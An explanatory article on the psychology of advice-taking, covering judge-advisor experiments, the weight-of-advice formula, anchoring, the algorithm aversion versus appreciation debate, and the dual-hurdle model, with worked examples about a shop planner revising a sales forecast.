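# How people revise algorithmic advice: judge-advisor and anchor-and-adjust models

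## What are the judge-advisor and anchor-and-adjust models?

Algorithms produce many of the numbers that organisations act on, such as demand forecasts and risk scores, but often a person makes the final decision and can change the number. For example, a planner who orders stock for a shop expects to sell 150 units of a product next month. The shop's forecasting algorithm predicts 200. She considers both figures and settles on 165.

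Psychologists who study judgement have two models of what the planner did. The judge-advisor model treats her 165 as a mixture of her own estimate and the algorithm's, and is used to work out how much each one counted. In the anchor-and-adjust model, she started at one number and moved away from it until she reached a figure she could accept.

### The judge-advisor experiment

In this research, the judge is whoever makes the final estimate, and the advisor is the source of the advice, which may be a person, a group or an algorithm. The planner's initial estimate (J) is 150, the algorithm's advice (A) is 200, and the planner's final estimate (F) is 165.

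Yaniv (2004) ran a typical version of the experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions on computers about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each question they typed a best estimate, plus a low and a high bound that they thought 95% likely to contain the true year. They learned that there would be a second round only after they had finished the first. In the second round, they saw each question again with their own earlier estimate and the estimate of an advisor identified only by a letter, then typed a final estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, the student's estimate for the canal's opening was 1905 and "advisor K's" was 1830. The students never saw the correct answers, but they earned a bonus of one shekel for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

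The students gave their initial estimates before seeing any advice, so the researcher knows where each of them started. The bonus gave them a reason to use the advice as well as they could, although Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that only some experiments of this kind pay for accuracy. The computer drew each piece of advice at random from fifty real estimates that other students had given in an earlier study, so its errors were those a student would meet by asking other students. In two further studies, Yaniv had the computer supply advice at a set distance from the judge's initial estimate. In one of them, it calculated the advice from that estimate, which gave him more control but made the advice less realistic.

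Like most later authors, Bailey and colleagues trace the procedure to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky credit that paper with raising the difficulty a judge faces when her advisors give conflicting advice.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, asked why people take advice. They trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgement task, then replaced the feedback with advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help. Judges took more from advisors with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap in experience, as expected if they were trying to be accurate. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the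 most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for a possible error. The amount of advice a person takes therefore reflects politeness and fear of blame as well as how good she thinks the advice is.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) used three studies to measure how heavily judges weighted advice and a fourth to measure how much they would pay for it. They also examined how advisors acquire a reputation and concluded that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain.

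Statistical advice appeared in this research early on. Yaniv cites a 1995 study by Lim and O'Connor in which judges combined their own forecasts with statistical ones and leaned towards their own. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a more recent study by Pálfi and colleagues (2022), which followed the same sequence as the Suez question. General practitioners read about patients whose symptoms could suggest cancer, estimated the probability of cancer, saw an algorithm's estimate and then revised their own.

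Løhre and Halkjelsvik fairly criticize most of these experiments because they ask students general-knowledge questions with little at stake and give them advice whether they want it or not. They found the same three steps in a Norwegian television game show, where contestants can win up to 100,000 kroner and choose when to ask for advice. Unlike the students and the contestants, the planner works with the same algorithm month after month and eventually finds out what sold.

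### The weight of advice

The standard measure in these experiments is the weight of advice, w, which is the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

w = (F − J) / (A − J)

For the planner, this is (165 − 150) / (200 − 150) = 15/50 = 0.3, so she moved 30% of the way to the advice. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial estimate. A student who changed 1905 to 1890 after seeing 1830 moved 15 of a possible 75 years, so w = 0.2.

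Other final estimates would have given the planner other weights:

| Final estimate (J = 150, A = 200) | w | What the planner did |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −0.2 | Moved away from the advice |
| 150 | 0 | Ignored the advice |
| 165 | 0.3 | Moved 30% of the way to it |
| 175 | 0.5 | Counted both numbers equally |
| 200 | 1 | Adopted the advice |
| 210 | 1.2 | Went past the advice |

Values below 0 or above 1 are rare. In Yaniv's first study, the final estimate fell between the initial estimate and the advice in over 95% of cases, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik report a similar figure for the literature as a whole. Such values aren't necessarily mistakes. A planner who starts at 150, sees the algorithm's 200 and ends at 210 may have remembered a promotion she had forgotten and added something for it, but it makes little sense to call her 210 an average of 150 and 200.

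The formula also gives no value for w when the judge's initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a small revision can produce a large weight. For example, a planner who starts at 199, sees advice of 200 and ends at 202 gets a weight of 3.

The formula does not include the actual outcome. The planner's weight is 0.3 whether the shop goes on to sell 150 units or 250, so judging whether a weight is too low or too high requires comparing the accuracy of the judge with that of the advisor. Egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight, and one's own estimate more, than their relative accuracy warrants. Judges in these experiments typically move about a third of the way to the advice, which researchers usually interpret as discounting because the halfway point tends to be the best estimate when judge and advisor are equally accurate.

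The benchmark weight of 0.5 applies only when the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. Løhre and Halkjelsvik give the example of advice that is itself the average of four people's independent estimates. With the judge's own, there are five estimates that deserve equal weight, so the advice should get a weight of 0.8. A judge who moves only halfway toward the advice gives her own estimate as much weight as the other four combined. A single advisor who knows more than the judge also deserves a weight above 0.5. An algorithm that draws on years of sales records may well know more than the planner, or it may be less accurate if the market has changed since.

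Yaniv and Kleinberger propose that judges discount advice because they have access to their own reasons but not to the advisor's. The planner remembers why she thought of 150, but the algorithm gives her the number 200 and perhaps nothing else. Yaniv predicted from this that people who know more about a question will discount advice more heavily, because they find more support for their own estimate, and his results agreed. Some researchers dispute the explanation, and Bailey and colleagues cite work by Trouche and colleagues (2018) as an example.

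### Anchor-and-adjust

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed the second model, in which people often estimate a quantity by adjusting a starting value. That value may come with the problem or from a partial calculation. Their main claim was that people typically adjust too little, so those who start from different values end with different estimates, each too close to its own starting point. This happened even when a wheel of fortune supplied the starting number. They called this effect anchoring.

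Tversky and Kahneman thought that people use anchor-and-adjust mainly for numerical predictions when a relevant value is available. A planner with a forecast on her screen is in roughly that position. They thought the method saves effort and usually works, but that people stop adjusting too soon.

In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich say that people adjust until they reach a plausible estimate. Suppose the planner finds any sales figure between 130 and 165 plausible, wherever she starts. If she starts at 200, she works down and stops at 165, the first plausible figure she reaches. If she starts at 100, she works up and stops at 130.

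Epley and Gilovich also point out that researchers had studied anchoring effects extensively long before they had good evidence that adjustment causes any of them. Finding that estimates stay close to a starting value does not show that people reached those estimates by moving step by step from that value and stopping short.

### Why the final number cannot tell the models apart

Both models fit the planner's 165, because their arithmetic is the same. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice gives

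F = J + w(A − J)

which describes a planner who starts at her own 150 and moves 0.3 of the way to the algorithm: 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 165. Multiplying out gives a weighted average,

F = (1 − w)J + wA

or 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 200 = 105 + 60 = 165. And the same expression can start from the advice:

F = A + (1 − w)(J − A)

This time the planner starts at 200 and moves 0.7 of the way back to her own estimate, which gives 200 − 0.7 × 50 = 165. The three calculations are the same equation written in different ways, so any final estimate that fits one fits the others. A researcher who has only the planner's first estimate, the algorithm's estimate and the final estimate therefore cannot tell whether she averaged the first two, started from her own or started from the algorithm's.

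The models differ in the process they describe, and the difference shows when the order of the numbers changes. A planner who always moves 30% of the way from the first number she sees toward the second ends at 165 if she starts with her own estimate of 150, and at 185 if she starts with the algorithm's 200. Her weight of advice rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although neither her knowledge nor the quality of the algorithm has changed. Insufficient adjustment therefore gives the algorithm too little weight when her own estimate comes first and too much when the algorithm's does. A planner who weighs the two numbers by how much she trusts each would reach the same figure in either order.

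The order also affects what anyone can measure. In the laboratory, the judge has to write down an initial estimate. At work, the software may show the forecast straight away, and then there is no J on record. The company's files contain the adjustment, meaning the change to the algorithm's number, which for the planner is 165 − 200 = −35. That adjustment is compatible with an initial estimate of 150 and a weight of 0.3, an initial estimate of 130 and a weight of 0.5, or a planner who thought 165 all along and ignored the algorithm. If the algorithm recommends one of two actions, such as approving or refusing a loan, the person can only accept the recommendation or choose the other action, so a weight of advice has no direct meaning.

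### Private information and the case for letting people change the number

Suppose the planner hears that a café that buys 40 units every month is about to close. The algorithm forecasts from past sales, which don't reflect the coming closure. The planner's knowledge of the closure is private information, meaning information that helps predict the outcome and that the judge has but the algorithm does not use. Last week's slow sales are not private information if the algorithm already uses them, and a planner who lowers the forecast because of them counts the same fact twice. A gloomy mood unrelated to sales is not private information either, because it doesn't help predict the outcome.

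Private information is the obvious reason to let a person change an algorithm's number. *Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2006) recommends a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which the judge relies completely on the model for the information it used and spends her own effort only on information it lacked. The planner should therefore subtract the café's 40 from the model's 200 and order 160. In a month with no such news, she should order 200.

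Suppose the planner's initial estimate is 150 in both months, once because of the café and once because she reads the sales records more pessimistically than the algorithm's forecast suggests. In the month of the closure, her final estimate of 160 gives w = 10/50 = 0.2. In the other month, her final estimate of 200 gives w = 1. No single weight describes the rule she used, even though it was sensible and she followed it in both months.

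Changing the algorithm's number can also make sense when the planner has no private information. When two estimates err in opposite directions, a figure between them is often closer to the truth than either. If the shop sells 170 units, the planner's 150 was 20 too low and the algorithm's 200 was 30 too high, but the halfway point of 175 is off by only 5. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that the gain depends on how often the truth lies between the two estimates. If the shop sells 210 instead, both estimates were too low, and the halfway point is off by 35 while the algorithm's estimate is off by 10.

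A company may also want someone who answers for the order, and that reason holds even if the planner's changes make the forecasts worse. For accuracy, the arguments lead to different advice in an ordinary month, when she has no special information. She should leave the forecast of 200 alone under divide-and-conquer, which assumes that the algorithm handles the sales records better than she does. Under the argument from opposite errors, she should move it a little towards her own figure, provided that her mistakes differ enough from the algorithm's.

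## How much weight do people give to an algorithm's advice?

In most experiments, people move toward advice but stay closer to their own estimate. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and grouped them by what the experimenters had told participants about the advisor. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested the advice was poor, as with a novice. They moved 37% when the description was neutral, as with "another participant", and 48% when it suggested the advice was good, as with an expert or the average of many people's estimates.

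For the planner who starts at 150 and sees advice of 200, those percentages give final estimates of 166, 168.5 and 174. Even a large difference in the advisor's apparent quality changes her order by only eight units.

Bailey and colleagues also tested whether the judge's age, gender or national culture mattered, and found no effect. The description of the advisor was the only characteristic that independently predicted the overall weight. When that description was neutral, judges gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts, than on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. A flattering description doesn't make advice accurate, and judges who misjudge the quality of advice will use too much or too little of it.

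### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger explain egocentric discounting by saying that judges know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Some of the studies that Bailey and colleagues review support this explanation. For example, people take more advice on hard questions, where they have few reasons of their own.

A rival explanation is that people think they are better than others. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked about 400 people, before they started the task, how confident they were in estimates from different sources. The average rating was 2.86 for their own estimate, 2.53 for another participant's and 3.76 for the algorithm's. Since they had not yet made or seen any estimates, they could hardly have rated themselves above other participants by comparing reasons. This belief may explain why people discount each other's advice, but it does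 not explain well why they discount advice from an algorithm they expect to do better than they will.

*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a third explanation, that people give less weight to any information they did not gather themselves. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, based on two sets of random draws. In some rounds, one person made both sets of draws. In others, two people made one set each and could then discuss what they had found. A red ball is equally informative whoever draws it, and drawing one takes no skill, so participants should have counted both sets equally.

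In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, participants adjusted their guesses 54% less in response to their partner's draws than to their own. The gap was 87% when the experimenter told them exactly what their partner had drawn, so poor communication was not the cause. In a second experiment with 292 adults, some participants sat next to their partner and watched the draws. These participants still adjusted their guesses 41% less in response to their partner's draws, which hidden reasons or doubts about the partner's competence cannot easily explain.

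The bias was weaker in a third experiment, with 4,489 people online in the UK and US. They responded 17% less to a partner's draws than to their own, and doubling the stakes did not reduce the bias. Most participants were unaware of it: the 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still responded 15% less to their partner's. Clicking a button to produce their own draws seems to have contributed to the bias. When the draws appeared without a click, the gap fell to 4%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

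By a rough calculation, this bias could explain some or all of ordinary discounting. A judge with a weight of advice of 0.37 gives her own estimate a weight of 0.63, so the advice counts about 41% less than her own estimate. The bias in the Chennai experiments was large enough to produce that gap alone, but the bias in the online experiment would produce less than half of it. The tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the other two explanations could still account for much of the discounting. Conlon and colleagues also studied information from other people, not from algorithms. If the bias extends to algorithms, a planner who has worked through the sales records herself will trust her own reading of them more than a forecast based on the same records.

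### The experiments that started the dispute

Researchers disagree about whether people discount advice from algorithms more than advice from other people. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than comparable advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which used it slightly differently, to mean choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm.

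In their first study, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the paid part of the study, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten paid rounds.

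The model's paid forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, and betting on the model would have earned $1.78 rather than $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect in two studies in which 410 and 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. They found it again when 354 people chose between the model and another participant, so the effect does not depend on people defending their own forecasts.

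People who saw the model beat the human were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the airline studies the difference was small enough to be chance. Across all five studies, they made up 83% of the people who saw both records. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither record and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants who saw only their own results lost much less confidence in themselves, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop was not statistically significant.

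Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked 6 exactly right.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite result with the judge-advisor procedure. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. Everyone saw the same number, so any difference in how much people relied on it had to come from the label.

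| Task | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with one person as the human advisor | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm's advice every time. But when Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials for the romantic attraction experiment, the researchers predicted, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

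The preference was much weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public, and gave all of them advice on the photograph and on three forecasts. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The experts gave advice less than the 30% weight typical in such experiments, whatever its label. On the forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the experts were less accurate when it came from an algorithm, because they gave it less weight than the public did.

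That last finding warrants some caution because it rests on three forecasts, and the advice was good on only two of them. The advice put the chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016 at 20%, and Tesla fell just short. It gave a 54% chance that the UK would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017, which happened. It gave only a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, which also happened. An expert who ignored the advice on sanctions may well have made a better forecast. The experts also heavily discounted advice from people, so their resistance was not specific to algorithms.

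The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. They add that other researchers often cite those studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed. Researchers still disagree about how far the results extend to other tasks, other ways of asking the question, and people who know an algorithm's record.

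### What later studies found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the largest review so far, covering 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

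The first of those effects is modest. Individual weights in the photograph experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so an effect of 0.27 standard deviations would raise the weight of advice by about 0.1. The planner's estimate is 50 units from the algorithm's, so she would move about five units further toward it. Forecasting demand is an impersonal task that many people would expect a computer to do well, so she is more likely to show slight appreciation of the algorithm than aversion to it.

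In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues set out to remedy algorithm aversion but could not produce it in their participants. They gave participants feedback showing that an algorithm was good but imperfect, which should have caused aversion if the earlier studies generalise. In two preregistered studies, participants still discounted identical advice less when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

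They had planned to test hybrid advice, which combines the judgements of a person and an algorithm, as a remedy. It got no more weight than purely algorithmic advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports a similar gap between how much people like hybrid advice and how much they use it. People said they preferred hybrid advice to either source alone, but the source did not affect how persuasive they found the advice. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the advisor was.

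*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) tested whether people use hybrid advice more when they have asked for it. Judges made geopolitical forecasts and could pick their advisor before deciding whether to revise. They tended to pick the hybrid when they could, but they revised their forecasts no differently, and having the option did not make them more accurate. Charging for advice helped more, as people asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask.

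Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, found that people expected hybrid advice to be the most accurate but did not use it more than advice from algorithms or human experts. People used every kind of source more when told how accurate it was, and used the more accurate sources most. This fits Bailey and colleagues' data, where the apparent quality of the advice mattered more than anything else about the situation. An organisation that wants people to use a good forecast should probably publish the forecast's accuracy record before spending money on making it look more human.

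Conversational AI complicates the question because it offers arguments as well as a number. In two surveys reported in Aydin and Malle's *Dissociated Responses to AI*, advice from an AI persuaded people as strongly as advice from a human. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 forecasting experiment, found that people gave similar average weights to advice from a personal AI (0.41) and a human expert (0.44).

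*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) examined people's decisions about donating real money after a conversation. Participants preferred a language model's advice to a human's, but they made the same donation decisions whether they had talked to the model, a human, or nobody. Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, which might have blurred the comparison, but the donation result was the same among those who did believe it.

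### Do the proposed reconciliations work?

One proposal is that choosing an advisor is different from deciding how much weight to give its advice. Suppose a judge gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice a weight of 0.30, as the average participant did in the photograph experiment. She shows algorithm appreciation because she gives the algorithm more weight than other people. But she still gives her own estimate a weight of 0.55 when the algorithm advises her, so if she had to rely on just one estimate, she might well choose her own. She could then count as averse to algorithms in an experiment that made her choose.

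However, having to choose does not by itself make people averse to algorithms. Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 75% chose the algorithm. In a further experiment with the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. The alternative therefore matters more than the act of choosing. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, sort studies by whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisors, their own judgement or some combination. This avoids much of the confusion, because a person who prefers her own estimate to an algorithm's may dislike advice in general.

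Researchers first attributed algorithm aversion to seeing the algorithm make mistakes, but the evidence for this is now mixed. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on algorithms less than on human advisors, especially for reporting decisions. Darrah and colleagues found algorithm appreciation despite such a record. They measured how much weight people gave the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose whether to delegate all their forecasts or none. Mistakes may make people less willing to delegate to an algorithm without making them trust its numbers less than a person's, but no one has settled this by using both measures in the same experiment.

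The weight people give to an algorithm's advice also depends on how they learn from its track record. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* found that experienced participants leaned towards whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. A planner who learns this way could abandon an algorithm that does slightly worse than she does in most months but prevents an occasional disaster.

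In a 2024 preprint, Logg and Schlund attribute the dispute to the difference between hypothetical and real judgements. Some evidence fits this explanation. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025), a strong majority in each of six countries preferred human decision-makers across ten imagined scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, people made real estimates that could win them money, and they relied more on the algorithm.

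The meta-analyses fit this explanation less well. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found more appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which would be surprising if people mostly expressed aversion without acting on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, in which people rated AI and human advice about equally as bystanders but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. Neither result refutes Logg and Schlund, because people can decide whether to follow advice without having real money or health at stake. But the results make it unlikely that the difference between hypothetical and real judgements explains the whole dispute.

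The difference between personal and impersonal tasks has the best support, because it predicts when the effect changes direction across a very large set of studies. It also explains why people might want a doctor for a decision about surgery and an algorithm for a sales forecast. Logg and colleagues found appreciation even for songs and romantic attraction, which sound personal, but this may be because participants were predicting other people's tastes, which is closer to forecasting sales than to choosing one's own partner. The other half of the explanation, that people prefer AI when they think it more capable, is less informative because it comes close to restating the preference. Himmelstein and Budescu's participants said they preferred humans on politics and algorithms on economics, but they were no more persuaded by the source they preferred.

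### Why an average weight doesn't show good use

Settling whether people show algorithm aversion or appreciation would not show whether they use algorithms well. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues gave some participants advice from one randomly chosen person and others advice from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24, so they again showed appreciation. But one person's advice deserved a weight of about 0.5, and the researchers reckoned that the algorithm's deserved 1. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by 0.66 and the person's by only 0.26, even though they gave the algorithm more weight.

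Giving advice too much weight can be just as bad as giving it too little. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, gave 1,445 online workers simple image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help. Many of them followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it. They did so less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences. The tasks didn't involve numerical estimates, but the same problem applies to numerical advice, because someone who always adopts the advice also adopts its errors.

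An average hides how much individuals differ, and it also hides whether people gave the algorithm weight in the right cases. Suppose three planners each estimate sales for the month of the café's closure and for an ordinary month. In both months, their initial estimate is 150 and the algorithm's forecast is 200. The shop then sells 160 in the first month and 200 in the second.

| Planner | Order in the café month (160 sold) | Order in the ordinary month (200 sold) | Average w | Average error |
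|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the forecast except for the café | 160 (w = 0.2) | 200 (w = 1) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Treats both months alike | 180 (w = 0.6) | 180 (w = 0.6) | 0.6 | 20 |
| Trusts the forecast in the wrong month | 200 (w = 1) | 160 (w = 0.2) | 0.6 | 40 |

All three planners have an average weight of 0.6, so a study that reported only the average would show no difference between them. But the first planner orders exactly the right amount in both months, while the third is wrong by 40 units each month.

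## Do people average, or do they choose?

Two planners can have the same average weight of advice even if only one of them combines her own estimate with the algorithm's forecast. Suppose one planner's estimate is 150 and the forecast is 200 every month. She always moves 40% of the way to the forecast, so she orders 170. A colleague with the same estimate and forecast always picks one or the other. He orders 200 in four months out of ten and 150 in the other six. His average order is (4 × 200 + 6 × 150) / 10 = 170 and his average weight is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.4, the same as hers.

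The difference affects accuracy. If the shop sells 175 units every month, she is off by 5 each time and he is off by 25. If it sells 210, which is more than either estimate, she is off by 40, while he is off by 10 in four months and by 60 in six, which also averages 40. So mixing helps when the truth lies between the two estimates, and makes no difference to the average error when it lies outside them. The colleague does better only if he can tell which number to trust. If the shop sold 200 in exactly the months when he followed the algorithm and 150 in the others, he would make no errors, and she would be off by 24 on average.

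Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people revising an estimate mostly either average the two estimates or choose one of them, and that they tend to favour choosing. They compared the strategies using a model with three factors: how likely a judge is to identify the better estimate, how much better it is, and how much the two estimates are based on the same information. In the model, averaging was more accurate than choosing across a wide range of common conditions. Most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

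People often choose between estimates even though they are able to average them. In the experiment reported in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, despite receiving identical feedback about the estimates' past accuracy. A planner might well average forecasts from two software packages but refuse to average her own forecast with one of theirs.

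### The dual-hurdle model

If people sometimes choose and sometimes average, a model with a single weight describes them badly. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents an alternative, Himmelstein's dual-hurdle model, which treats each revision as two steps.

In the first step, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. Declining gives a weight of 0 and adopting gives a weight of 1, and in either case the process ends there. Only a judge who compromises goes on to the second step, in which she settles on a weight somewhere between 0 and 1. The model draws that weight from a beta distribution, a flexible family of probability distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. In symbols:

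w = 0, with probability p(decline)

w = 1, with probability p(adopt)

w ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ)), with probability 1 − p(decline) − p(adopt)

Here μ is the average weight among compromises, and φ controls how tightly the weights cluster around it. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 2, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Raising φ to 50 puts about two-thirds of the weights between 0.43 and 0.57.

The probabilities in the first step depend on features of the case, such as the distance between the initial estimate and the advice. The model adds these features up, each with its own coefficient, into a score x for declining and a score y for adopting:

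p(decline) = exp(x) / (1 + exp(x) + exp(y))

p(adopt) = exp(y) / (1 + exp(x) + exp(y))

The 1 in the denominator stands for compromising, so exp(x) is the probability that the judge declines divided by the probability that the judge compromises. The same features also determine μ and φ through separate scores z and v, with μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and φ = exp(v). A feature can therefore make the judge less likely to compromise without changing how far the judge moves when compromising.

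Suppose exp(x) is 1/2 and exp(y) is 1/6 for a third planner. She then declines 30% of the time, adopts 10% of the time and compromises in the remaining 60%. If she moves halfway on average when she compromises, her overall average weight is

p(adopt) + p(compromise) × μ = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4

which is the same as for the other two planners. But whenever she does compromise, she treats the two numbers as equals. Her average falls below 0.5 only because she declines more often than she adopts. Training her to give the algorithm more weight in her compromises would miss the problem, which lies in the months when she doesn't use the forecast at all.

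When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three earlier studies with the model, some of the conclusions changed. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, algorithm appreciation arose at the first step: people were more likely to copy the algorithm's number outright, but the label did not affect how far they moved when they compromised. This held for experts as well as the public, although the experts' average weights had suggested that they resisted every kind of advice. Himmelstein and Budescu also found some previously undetected algorithm appreciation in their own forecasting study, for forecasts with a long time horizon.

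The reanalysis also shows that the refusals explain only part of egocentric discounting. In the third study, where participants estimated distances between capital cities, the tendency to favour one's own estimate came mainly from the compromises, even though weights of exactly 0 lower the average a lot.

Himmelstein and Budescu call the first step low-effort and the second high-effort, but the weights don't measure effort. A planner who spent an hour checking the forecast before keeping her estimate of 150 would get a weight of 0. If she changed 150 to 152 without much thought, her weight would be 0.04, and the model would classify her as compromising.

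*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, reports the widest test so far. This meta-analysis applies the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common strategy, and people fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But strategies varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

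Despite the apparent contradiction, this may be compatible with Soll and Larrick's finding that people favour choosing, because the dual-hurdle model splits choosing into two categories, declining the advice and adopting it. If people compromised in 45% of cases, declined in 40% and adopted in 15%, compromise would be the most common response even though people chose one of the two numbers in 55% of cases. The model also counts every weight strictly between 0 and 1 as a compromise, even a weight of 0.04, where a planner has barely moved. The abstract gives no percentages, so we can't tell from it how far the two findings really differ. But the results it reports make it unsafe to assume that one strategy is typical of people in general.

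### How the weight depends on distance

Whether a judge moves at all depends partly on how far the advice is from her own estimate. Yaniv found that judges gave less weight to more distant advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that judges with several advisors heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. But Yaniv had sorted distances only into near, intermediate and far. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) used a finer scale in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* and found that judges also give little weight to advice that is very near.

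In the first of the six experiments, 27 students made 60 estimates of the flying distance between EU capitals. They believed that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people in an earlier experiment, but a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's estimate by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest to their initial estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. This rate fell sharply as the gap grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 20%. As a result, the average weight on the advice rose steeply at first and then slowly declined. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in various foods, produced the same pattern, although students kept their initial estimates somewhat less often.

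Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat advice close to their own estimate as agreeing with it. A planner who expects to sell 150 units and sees a forecast of 155 may therefore leave her number alone. Consistent with this, the students became more confident after seeing near advice, even though they hardly changed their estimates. In the first experiment, advice more than 35% to 40% away gave them no extra confidence. A weight of 0 therefore doesn't always mean that the judge ignored the advice, because she may have used it to check her own estimate.

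People can move further even as the weight they give to advice falls. In both experiments, students changed their estimates more when the advice was further away. The planner might go from 150 to 170 when the forecast is 200, and from 150 to 180 when it is 250. She moves 30 units instead of 20, but her weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3 because the distance has doubled. Yaniv had based his prediction on a theory of attitude change in which a message too far from a person's opinion moves that person less than a moderately distant one. Schultze and colleagues found no such reversal, and their results better fit a simpler account in which larger disagreements produce larger revisions.

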